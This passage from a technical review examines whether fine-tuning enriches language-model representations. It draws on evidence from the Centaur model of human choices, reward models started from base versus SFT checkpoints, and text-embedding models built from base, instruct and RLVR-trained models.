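3. They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur did significantly worse after every change, so it uses the context. But without instructions, or with the misleading instruction, it still predicted people's choices better than the task-specific models on all four tasks. It also beat Llama on two of them. Given only the sequence of choices, it still outperformed the task-specific models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

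The tests without instructions support the first part of that conclusion well. The misleading order is a weaker test of understanding because, after the first few rounds, the transcript shows that the person has been pressing keys besides J, so ignoring the order is a reasonable way to predict their next choice. Testing only the first round, before any choices appear in the text, would avoid this conflict.

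*Centaur: A model without a theory* also reports that Centaur behaves in highly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or when experiments are changed in simple ways. In tests by Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

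Binz and colleagues had more favourable results for reaction times. People usually take longer when a choice is more uncertain, so the researchers used the uncertainty in each model's predictions to explain nearly four million response times. The regression explained 87% of the variance with Centaur's uncertainty and 75% with Llama's. Both figures include variance from differences between groups in the data, which the regression fits separately, so the gap between the models is more informative than the 87% itself. The response times came from experiments in Psych-101, so this tests transfer from choices to another measure in familiar tasks.

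The choice histories make it hard to tell whether fine-tuning made the representations richer in meaning. A model that learns how often people repeat a button press will predict new participants better, and probably new slot-machine tasks too, even if its representations of words don't improve. To measure transfer of meaning, researchers would have to compare Centaur and Llama on single choices with no history, where only the content of the question can help.

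### Predicted and generated behaviour

It is also easier for a model to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones than to behave like a person on its own. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a model that repeats the last choice most of the time. In a task where one slot machine pays out more often until the machines suddenly swap, this model predicts most choices correctly because people mostly stay with one machine, but it may never switch machines when it plays by itself.

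They let Centaur play such a game, feeding its own choices and their outcomes back into the text. The first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the probabilities swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur had predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted less to the swap than Llama. In some runs it never switched. The result shows that a model can predict choices better without behaving more like a person. It doesn't show what fine-tuning on Psych-101 did to the base model, because the data for the prediction test came from a learning model instead of people, and the supplement specifies the instruct version of Llama for comparison.

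Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In this test, people have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. A task-specific model predicted people's choices and reproduced their behaviour better than Centaur did. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

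Binz and colleagues had also tested generated behaviour, with better results. In a slot-machine task that measures how people explore their options, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. In the same task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Centaur can evidently earn a similar average reward with a different strategy, though the two papers' findings on exploration are hard to reconcile fully.

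When the Nature paper appeared, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. He expected later versions to improve and called this one "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". In their paper, Namazova and colleagues acknowledge his feedback on using and evaluating Centaur.

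### Brain activity after training on choices

The only evidence on Centaur that comes directly from its internal vectors is a comparison with brain recordings. Binz and colleagues used recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They fitted encoding models, again with a PCA step, to predict brain activity from Centaur's and Llama's vectors before each choice and after each piece of feedback. Centaur's vectors predicted the activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared.

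This result shows transfer from choices to a different measure, but the task was still close to the training data. Because of the PCA step, tuning could also have raised the score just by increasing the variance along directions that matter for the next choice, such as one that encodes whether the last choice earned a reward.

A second dataset, unrelated to decision-making, came from five people who read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. The researchers mainly wanted to confirm that tuning hadn't weakened the match between the model's representations and brain activity. Pooled across layers, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. The difference wasn't significant at any single layer. Neighbouring layers of one model produce similar vectors, so pooling them as if they were separate experiments would make the interval too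 narrow. The result supports the view that tuning did no harm, but it is very weak evidence that tuning generally improved how Centaur represents language.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues object that a better match with brain activity doesn't imply shared mechanisms, because similar task structures for the model and people could also produce the match. They also gave other language models a description of the two-step task at test time, without tuning them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. They report high correlations with brain activity for models without task-specific tuning too, but their method used text the models generated, not their internal vectors, so it doesn't test whether tuning changed Centaur's representations.

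### Transfer between kinds of judgment

The broadest test of Centaur used six more experimental designs outside its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur captured human behaviour in all of them, while smaller models and models without the tuning did so less consistently. Moral dilemmas are especially relevant because a person's previous button presses should be less useful for predicting their response to the next dilemma than their choice of the next slot machine. Choice habits are therefore a less convincing explanation for Centaur's results on the dilemmas.

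Even so, Centaur's results can't show which training judgments helped, because Psych-101 mixes judgments of object similarity with gambling, memory and learning tasks. To test whether similarity judgments improve moral predictions, researchers would have to tune one copy of Llama on similarity alone and another on, say, gambling choices, with equal amounts of data. A third copy, tuned on the same choices in shuffled order, would show how much of any improvement comes from learning the answer format. Researchers could then separate changes in the representations from changes in the answers by comparing linear probes on the frozen vectors of all three copies with probes on those of the original Llama.

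Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the vectors themselves, though they didn't train on human judgments. Their synonym-trained models also improved on classification tasks that used a linear probe on the frozen vectors. This gain is harder to attribute to geometry alone. Replacing the synonyms with random words didn't produce the same gains, so the improvement depended on what the training words meant. The models also got better at multiple-choice questions about science and facts, but on common-sense questions they did no better than models given ordinary next-token training on the same text.

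## Reward models started from base and tuned models

SFT trains a model to imitate single answers, whereas reward models predict which of two answers people prefer. Reward models do better when developers start them from a fine-tuned model than from a base model. Ahrabian and colleagues found a gain of 11.3 percentage points when they trained on a small set of preferences. *RewardBench 2* reports a gain of 3.3 points on a different benchmark, after training on about 350,000 preferences. Neither result shows that the fine-tuned vectors held more meaning before preference training, because that training changed the whole network in both cases.

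### The scoring head and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Its scoring layer, the head, turns the last layer's vector at the final token, $h(x,y)$, into a single number:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

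$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the better answer a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 12 and 11. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

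For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.31 when the preferred answer is ahead by 1. Write $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the two vectors. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)(h_w - h_l), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_w} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = (1-p)\,w$$

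Training moves the head's weights $w$ towards the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' vectors, as it would for a linear probe. It also changes the rest of the network so that the preferred answer's vector moves along $w$ and the rejected answer's vector moves in the opposite direction. A trained reward model's accuracy therefore depends on both what the vectors encoded at the start and what the network learned from the preferences.

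### Practical reasons for a fine-tuned start

*RewardBench 2* describes starting the first reward model from an SFT model as standard practice. It cites, among others, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which extended the approach from summaries to instructions in general. The practice is convenient, and it means the reward model starts from the same SFT checkpoint as the model whose text it will score. Stiennon and colleagues penalised drift from this checkpoint partly to keep the outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training.

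A mismatch between a reward model's starting checkpoint and the model it is used to train can reduce the gains from training. *RewardBench 2* trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models had started from Tulu checkpoints and learned from matching prompts. They raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7, even though their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three others had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores, 69.4 to 72.9, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

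A developer who plans to train an SFT model with reinforcement learning therefore has good reason to start the reward model from the same checkpoint, whether or not its representations are richer than the base model's. None of the 17 reward models started from a base model, so the experiment doesn't show how well that would have worked.

### The gain with a small preference dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues started reward models from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and from several post-trained versions of it. They trained each model for one pass through the same preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. They tried ten learning rates for each model and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies, and guessing would score 50.

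| Starting point | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
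| Hermes 3 (SFT and DPO) | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

The paper gives the gain from SFT as 15.5%, but this is relative to the base model's score. In percentage points, the gain is 11.3. The gains by category are also relative:

| Category | Relative gain from SFT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 31.8% | 17.1 |
| Safety | 31.2% | 20.2 |
| Reasoning | 8.5% | 6.7 |

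Chat Hard and Safety together account for 82% of the overall gain. On Chat, the reward model built from the base model was already right 93.9% of the time, so the base model either already had what it needed to tell a good ordinary reply from a poor one or could learn it from a small dataset. On Chat Hard, the same reward model did little better than guessing.

The score fell with further post-training, by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that these stages concentrate on alignment with human preferences and slightly weaken other abilities. They found the drop in Reasoning surprising, because the reinforcement learning stage was meant to improve mathematics, but they point out that 69% of the Reasoning pairs test whether code is correct. Starting from Hermes 3 gave a Reasoning score 5.1 points lower than starting from the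 base model, so starting from a model that has been through SFT can also give worse results in some categories.

An 11-point gap is far too large to be sampling error with this many test pairs. The smaller differences among the reward models started from tuned models are less certain, because the paper gives one score for each and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

### The gain with 350,000 preferences

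*RewardBench 2* makes a similar comparison with much more preference data and a harder test. The combined training set has about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 80,000 selected from existing preference datasets, so most of the preferences come from an AI model rather than people.

The test has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model scores four answers and must rank the only correct one highest, so guessing would score 25%. The Focus domain, for example, tests whether it scores an on-topic answer above off-topic ones. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

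| Starting point | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
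| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B (base) | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Starting from the SFT model gave a score 3.3 points higher than starting from the Llama base model. Starting from the Instruct models gave larger gains over their base models, 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, but those gains may come partly from preference training. More than half of the Qwen gain comes from Ties.

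The 3.3-point difference is less certain than it looks. If the answers to different prompts are independent and Ties is treated as ordinary accuracy, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points, though probably somewhat less because all the models face the same prompts. Scores also vary between training runs. The paper lists two pairs of reward models with the same start, data, learning rate and number of passes, and the scores within each pair differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points. Each figure in the table is also the best of several runs, and the researchers did most of their early tuning of training settings on the SFT start, which may favour that start.

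The choice of pretrained model mattered as much as SFT did. Starting from the Qwen base model instead of the Llama base model also added 3.3 points, and on maths the reward model started from Qwen base did better than every one started from a Llama model. Ahrabian and colleagues similarly found that replacing a Llama 3 chat model with the best chat model of similar size raised the score by a relative 3 to 14%.

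The two studies disagree about the later stages of post-training. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models started from the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints scored 0.5 points higher than those started from the SFT checkpoint, a difference well within the noise. When trained only on the GPT-4o comparisons, they scored slightly lower. The best starting point does seem to depend on the domain, since Safety and Focus scores were highest from the SFT checkpoint, while scores in the other domains were as high or higher from the later checkpoints.

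### A head start in learning

SFT may simply let a reward model learn from fewer preferences. If so, the advantage of starting from an SFT model should shrink as the preference data grows, and the two studies fit this pattern. With the small dataset, the reward model started from the SFT model made 42% fewer errors than the one started from the base model (error rates of 15.8% versus 27.1%). With 350,000 preferences, it made 9% fewer (31.8% versus 35.1%). The comparison is rough because the studies used different tests and preference data.

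With the small dataset, the reward model started from the base model did worst on Chat Hard (53.7) and Safety (64.7), where guessing scores 50. With the large one, it scored 83.2 on Focus and 82.7 on Safety, where guessing scores 25. *RewardBench 2* introduced these two domains to improve on the older benchmark's categories, though the new questions may be easier in some respects. With enough preference data, a reward model evidently doesn't need to start from an SFT model to judge refusals and off-topic answers fairly well.

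That doesn't prove that the base model's vectors already held the relevant distinctions, because training on hundreds of thousands of comparisons could have added them. The choice of preference data had a large effect. Reward models started from the same SFT model scored 71.3 on Focus after training on the GPT-4o comparisons alone and 93.7 after training on the selected datasets alone. The 22-point difference is about four times the gain from starting with the SFT model.

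More data may not fully remove the effect of the starting model. *RewardBench 2* used reward models to rank the answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own starting model or its family higher than other reward models did. This tendency remained among reward models trained on the same preference data.

The random head could also explain a difference, because it can cause the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. The distortion could be worse for a base model if its weights have to change more before the reward model works. Training the head alone first would reduce this risk. Neither study reports the accuracy after such a stage, which would depend on the starting model's unchanged vectors.

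Huang and colleagues trained reward models with four random seeds at each of three model sizes, using the same learning rate throughout, but they started all of them from SFT models. Repeating this design with both base and SFT models as starting points, and with several amounts of preference data, would show whether the SFT advantage is larger than the variation between runs and whether it disappears as the data grows.

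### Overlap between tuning data and the test

SFT may also teach the conventions that the benchmarks score as correct. One Safety prompt in *RewardBench 2* is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct answer is a refusal, and the three wrong answers give instructions. A base model's vectors could encode that such a device is dangerous without encoding that an assistant should refuse. Developers decide when an assistant should refuse, and SFT can teach that decision by including refusals among its example answers.

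Ahrabian and colleagues similarly attribute the gains on Chat Hard and Safety to "dense exposure to related samples" in post-training. Tulu 3's training data is especially likely to overlap with the tests, because several of the model's developers also worked on both versions of RewardBench. The data and the tests therefore probably reflect similar views about which requests to refuse.

Factuality and maths depend much less on such conventions, so they should also have improved if SFT had generally enriched the model's representations. In *RewardBench 2*, the reward model started from the SFT model scored 1.3 points higher on factuality and 3.3 points lower on maths than the one started from the Llama base model, and both differences are within sampling error. The clearest gains were 7.1 points on Safety and 5.7 on Focus. Starting from Qwen Instruct, which had different tuning data, gave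 no better Safety score than starting from its base model, as expected if the Safety gain depends on how closely the refusals in the tuning data match those in the test.

The 6.7-point Reasoning gain in the smaller study is harder to explain this way, because a program is either correct or not. Overlap could still contribute if the tuning data contained similar programming problems. The base model might also have caught up with more preference data, since the small dataset gave it little chance to learn to judge code. Still, the gain is the best sign in these results that SFT improved more than the model's grasp of conventions about good answers.

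*RewardBench 2* concludes that capabilities from post-training appear to carry over to the reward model. The results support this, but they don't show whether post-training adds new abilities, such as recognising a correct proof, or rearranges representations so that existing abilities are easier to use, because a reward model would inherit either change.

### Preferences read from frozen states

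Freezing the model removes most of these complications, because only the probe learns from the preferences. Kirin froze Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a fine-tuned model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The preference data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which a person chose between two final replies to the same conversation.

The first version of the study reported that a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. After several corrections, the probe's accuracy is 61.5% using the vectors from the last pass through the layers, or 60.6% using all four passes. Most of the drop comes from correcting a mistake in separating training and test data, which is a different mistake from the ordering mistake that inflated the nonlinear evaluator's 95.2%.

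For each pair, the study computed the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected replies, $\Delta = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$. It then entered the pair in the dataset twice, once as $\Delta$ with the label "preferred reply first" and once as $-\Delta$ with the opposite label. The probe had no constant term, so its scores for the two entries were exact opposites:

$$w^\top(-\Delta) = -\,w^\top \Delta$$

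A probe that classifies one entry correctly must therefore classify the other correctly too. Because the study split the dataset by entry rather than by pair, the test set contained mirror images of training examples. On those examples, the 84.5% score measured how well the probe fit its training data. A linear probe with 2,048 weights can fit a small dataset closely even if the labels are arbitrary.

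The same kind of split had the opposite effect on a probe that labelled each reply separately. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply to the same conversation, with the opposite label. The probe learned to associate features of the conversation with that label and tended to repeat it, so it was right only 21.75% of the time. Kirin had cited this low score as evidence that the model stores preferences only as comparisons, but has since withdrawn that evidence.

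The second version split the data by pair, and the linear probe's accuracy fell to 56.5%. That figure was too low because the study had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the replies are. The cut made the two texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with, and the study counted all 649 as errors. For the current figures, the study kept the end of each conversation and gave half credit for identical texts.

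Kirin also briefly compares the base and tuned models, but only using the second version's flawed procedure. The linear probe scored 55.5% on the Ouro base model, 56.5% on Ouro-Thinking and 57.0% on Ouro-RLTT, a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Only the 1.5-point gap between the base model and Ouro-RLTT was distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5), so the gap between the base model and Ouro-Thinking could be chance.

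The mistake lowered all three scores in the same way, since the same 649 pairs were identical for every model. On the other 7,351 pairs, the base model scores about 60.4%, Ouro-Thinking 61.5% and Ouro-RLTT 62.0%. Fine-tuning thus made human preferences at most slightly easier to predict from these models' vectors with a linear probe, and nearly all the information the probe could use was already in the base model.

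This is far less than the 11.3 points that SFT added to a fully trained reward model, as would be expected if much of that gain came from faster learning or overlap with the test. But the frozen-state comparison covers only one small model family with an unusual design and one dataset with noisy labels. The probe also uses an average over up to 384 tokens, whereas a reward model uses only the final token. A linear probe could miss content that fine-tuning encoded nonlinearly. Kirin's stronger nonlinear readers reached about 65% on the tuned models, but there is no base-model result to compare with this.

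## Text embeddings built from base and tuned models

Tuned models have an advantage over base models as a starting point for reward models, but almost none as a starting point for text embeddings. When researchers give a base model and its instruct version the same embedding training, the two usually finish within a point of each other on retrieval tests. One small Qwen model is a clear exception, with the tuned version finishing 12 points behind its base. Before embedding training, the gaps are larger, and either version may score higher.

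### How a language model becomes an embedding model

A text embedding is one vector for a whole text, so a search engine can match passages to a question by comparing vectors. To build an embedding model, developers remove the layer that predicts the next token, then average the final layer's token vectors or take the last one. Some also let every token attend to later tokens.

Contrastive training then changes the weights so that related texts get similar vectors. Each example has a query $q$, a matching passage $p^+$ and a set $N$ of passages that don't match. Some of these are hard negatives, which resemble the right passage, and the others belong to different queries in the same batch. The usual loss is called InfoNCE:

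$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{p \in N} e^{\cos(q,\,p)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is often 0.02, so small differences in cosine similarity change the loss a lot. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and there is one wrong passage. The loss is 0.007 if the wrong passage's similarity is 0.70, 0.69 if it is 0.80, and 2.58 if it is 0.85. With a single wrong passage, this is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\cos/\tau$ as the score.

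The loss depends only on cosine similarity, so a model can lower it just by shrinking a large nuisance coordinate like the one in the earlier three-word example.

### What MTEB measures

Researchers usually compare embedding models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) used an English version with 56 datasets in seven categories, including 15 for retrieval, 12 for classification, 11 for clustering and 10 for sentence similarity. For the similarity datasets, people rated how close two sentences are in meaning, and a model's score is the rank correlation between their ratings and the cosine similarities of its embeddings.

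The sentence-similarity tasks in MTEB are the closest to the word judgments discussed earlier, but they make up less than a fifth of the benchmark. An embedding model can raise its MTEB average by getting better at finding documents, even if it doesn't match human similarity ratings any better.

### Base and instruct models before contrastive training

In *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*, Zhang, Bi and Guo (2025) tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B before and after contrastive training. Before training, they asked each model for one word to represent a query or passage and used the hidden state where that word would begin. They ranked passages by similarity to the query and scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant documents come first. After training, they used MRR@10, which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.

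| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Text retrieval, before training | Code retrieval, before training | Web search, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.345 | 0.196 | 0.423 |
| Instruct | 0.322 | 0.174 | 0.423 |
| Coder | 0.376 | 0.299 | 0.419 |
| Coder Instruct | 0.390 | 0.314 | 0.418 |
| Math | 0.253 | 0.157 | 0.415 |
| Math Instruct | 0.277 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.283 | 0.177 | 0.413 |

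Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms the general model's text retrieval but helps the coding and mathematics models. Almost all of the drop in text retrieval comes from one dataset, ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument. Without ArguAna, the averages are 0.349 for the base model and 0.348 for the instruct model. Across all six text datasets, the instruct model did better on three and worse on three. On code, it did better on five of the ten datasets and worse on the other five, with some large gains and some large losses.

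Scores before training also depend heavily on how the researcher gets a vector from the model. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 22.1 on 15 MTEB datasets with the last token's vector and 44.0 with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. A gap of two or three points between a base and a tuned model could easily change or reverse with a different prompt or pooling method.

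### The same models after contrastive training

Zhang and colleagues then trained every version on about 500,000 queries from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, and tested it on 6,980 others. The base and instruct models had the same MRR@10 and differed by at most 0.001 on the other measures on this test set. On two smaller test sets, the instruct model scored 0.006 higher.

Luo, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Foundations for Next-Gen Dense Retrieval*, compared base and chat versions of four models, also after training on MS MARCO. In a second experiment, they put an instruction such as "Given a web search query, retrieve relevant passages that answer the query" before each training query, and tested the models on six datasets. Five of the six came from outside MS MARCO, including questions about finance and scientific claims. The table gives NDCG@10 on a scale of 0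 to 100:

| Starting model | MS MARCO, base to chat | Six datasets with instructions, base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 43.3 to 43.3 | 47.4 to 46.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 46.8 to 47.0 | 52.5 to 52.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 48.3 to 48.6 | 56.7 to 56.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0 to 48.7 | 56.8 to 56.9 |

The chat models scored 0.1 points lower on average than the base models, although Luo and colleagues had expected them to make better use of the instructions. By comparison, increasing the Qwen base model from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters added 9.3 points.

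The chat and instruct models had gone through preference training or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. SFT could have improved the starting point and the later stages could have undone the improvement, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in five models from three model generations, which seems unlikely.

The DeepSeek model in the first table gives a more direct test of SFT, because it can be compared with the Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. Before contrastive training, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the mathematics model on both text and code. After contrastive training, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.413 and 0.415. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the DeepSeek model with the general Qwen base model, and suggest that training for long reasoning makes a model worse at retrieval. The mathematics model is the fairer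 comparison, and it already had most of that deficit before SFT.

### Why contrastive training removes the gap

If two models differ before contrastive training and match after it, they most likely encoded much the same content with different geometry. Contrastive training could also have added content that one of them lacked, and there is some opportunity for this when training on half a million labelled queries. BehnamGhader and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training without labels.

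The researchers first let each token attend to later tokens, then trained each model to predict masked words in Wikipedia text. In the contrastive stage, they passed each sentence through the model twice, randomly switching off different units each time. The two resulting vectors formed a matching pair, and other sentences served as non-matching examples. Wikipedia was probably in the models' pretraining data, so the researchers think it is fair to assume that these steps taught the models little beyond how to use later tokens and represent a whole sentence.

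They also tested a method called Echo, which involves no training. It gives the model the text twice and pools only the second copy, whose tokens can draw on the complete first copy. The table shows scores on MTEB's ten sentence-similarity datasets:

| Model | Text given once, no training | Text given twice, no training | After training without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 49.2 | 59.4 | 71.6 |
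| Llama-2-7B-chat | 63.4 | 68.0 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.6 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.8 | 67.4 | 75.9 |

Giving Mistral the text twice raised its agreement with human ratings by 15 points without changing its weights, so the first column clearly understates what these models can represent about sentence meaning. A difference of five or ten points in that column between a base model and a tuned model would be weak evidence that they represent different content. BehnamGhader and colleagues don't compare the chat and instruct models with their base versions, so we can't tell from their results whether such a gap exists.

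Research on base models also suggests that pretraining provides most of what a model needs to produce good embeddings. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) tested adding a stage of contrastive training before the main fine-tuning. This raised the retrieval score of XLM-R, an older and smaller model, by 8.2 points but made a negligible difference to Mistral-7B. Luo and colleagues found that the Llama-2-7B base model scored 39.0 on MS MARCO after 100 training steps, or 12,800 queries, and 47.8 after the full 3,700 steps. Comparing the base and chat versions over the first 100 steps would show whether SFT gives an early advantage that longer training obscures, as it may for reward models.

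Developers don't seem to see an instruct model as the obvious starting point for embeddings either. According to *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025), the Qwen 3 embedding models started from the pretrained Qwen 3 models.

### Embeddings from reasoning models

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a better starting point for embedding models. It trained each pair of models on the same 1.6 million examples, with three random seeds, and evaluated them on a multilingual version of MTEB, a set of code tasks and BRIGHT, a benchmark for retrieval that requires reasoning.

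| Starting model | Further training | Multilingual MTEB | Code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RLVR | 51.25 to 51.27 | 57.41 to 57.53 | 14.05 to 13.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | 54.73 to 54.54 | 58.98 to 58.72 | 17.71 to 17.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | RLVR | 46.19 to 46.25 | 45.47 to 45.87 | 9.02 to 9.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 59.85 to 59.79 | 63.90 to 64.57 | 18.10 to 18.17 |
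| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | SFT | 53.50 to 41.47 | 55.29 to 56.28 | 13.06 to 13.71 |

RLVR gave no consistent advantage and changed no score by more than 0.7 points. The paper calls the results statistically identical, which is slightly too strong, because Qwen3-4B's 0.67-point gain on code is far larger than the variation between seeds.

To explain this, the study compared models at three levels, using the vectors of individual tokens from every layer:

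1. **Representation.** Do the same dimensions do the same job in both models? The researchers found the rotation $O$ that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's, then measured how far each dimension maps to a single counterpart:

$$H_{\text{inv}} = 1 + \frac{1}{D \log D}\sum_{i,j} O_{ij}^2 \log O_{ij}^2$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions. A perfect one-to-one match scores 1. A random rotation of these 1,536-dimensional vectors would score about 0.10.

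2. **Geometry.** Are the vectors arranged in the same way? CKA compares the overall arrangement. Neighbour overlap takes the nearest vectors to each token in both models and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct ones.

3. **Function.** Does a linear probe fitted to one model also work on the other? The probe classified news articles by topic.

The main SFT example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Nvidia produced the RLVR example by training DeepSeek's model further.

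| Measure | SFT pair, before contrastive training | SFT pair, after | RLVR pair, before | RLVR pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match, mathematical reasoning | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.161 | 0.864 |
| One-to-one match, general exam questions | 0.223 | 0.711 | 0.834 | 0.981 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.455 | 0.451 |

An overlap of 0.455 means about three of the five neighbours are the same, while 0.052 means about half a neighbour is the same on average. CKA also fell sharply after SFT and stayed high after RLVR, and the probe transferred better between the RLVR models. These results are the basis for the paper's claim that SFT restructures the "semantic landscape" while RLVR works within it.

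### How strong the contrast with SFT is

The measurements show that SFT rearranged this model's vectors far more than RLVR did, but not whether it changed their content. Rotating all the vectors can reduce the one-to-one match to chance without changing any cosine similarity. The probe test has a similar limitation, which the paper proves. If the tuned vectors are $Y = XA$ for some reversible matrix $A$, they hold exactly the same linear information as the base vectors $X$. But a probe with weights $w$ fitted to $X$ gives $XAw$ instead of $Xw$ when applied to $Y$, so it can fail. A new probe fitted to $Y$ would recover the original accuracy with the weights $A^{-1}w$.

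Rotation alone can't explain the low CKA and neighbour overlap, because neither measure changes when the vectors rotate. The low values do show a change in geometry, but uneven stretching could produce that change without adding or removing content.

The comparison between training methods also rests on very little evidence. The analysis of the starting models includes only one SFT pair, and the tuned model in that pair was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, which are unlike ordinary instructions and answers. The SFT and RLVR examples also differ in their data and amount of training, so the loss function may not explain any difference in their results.

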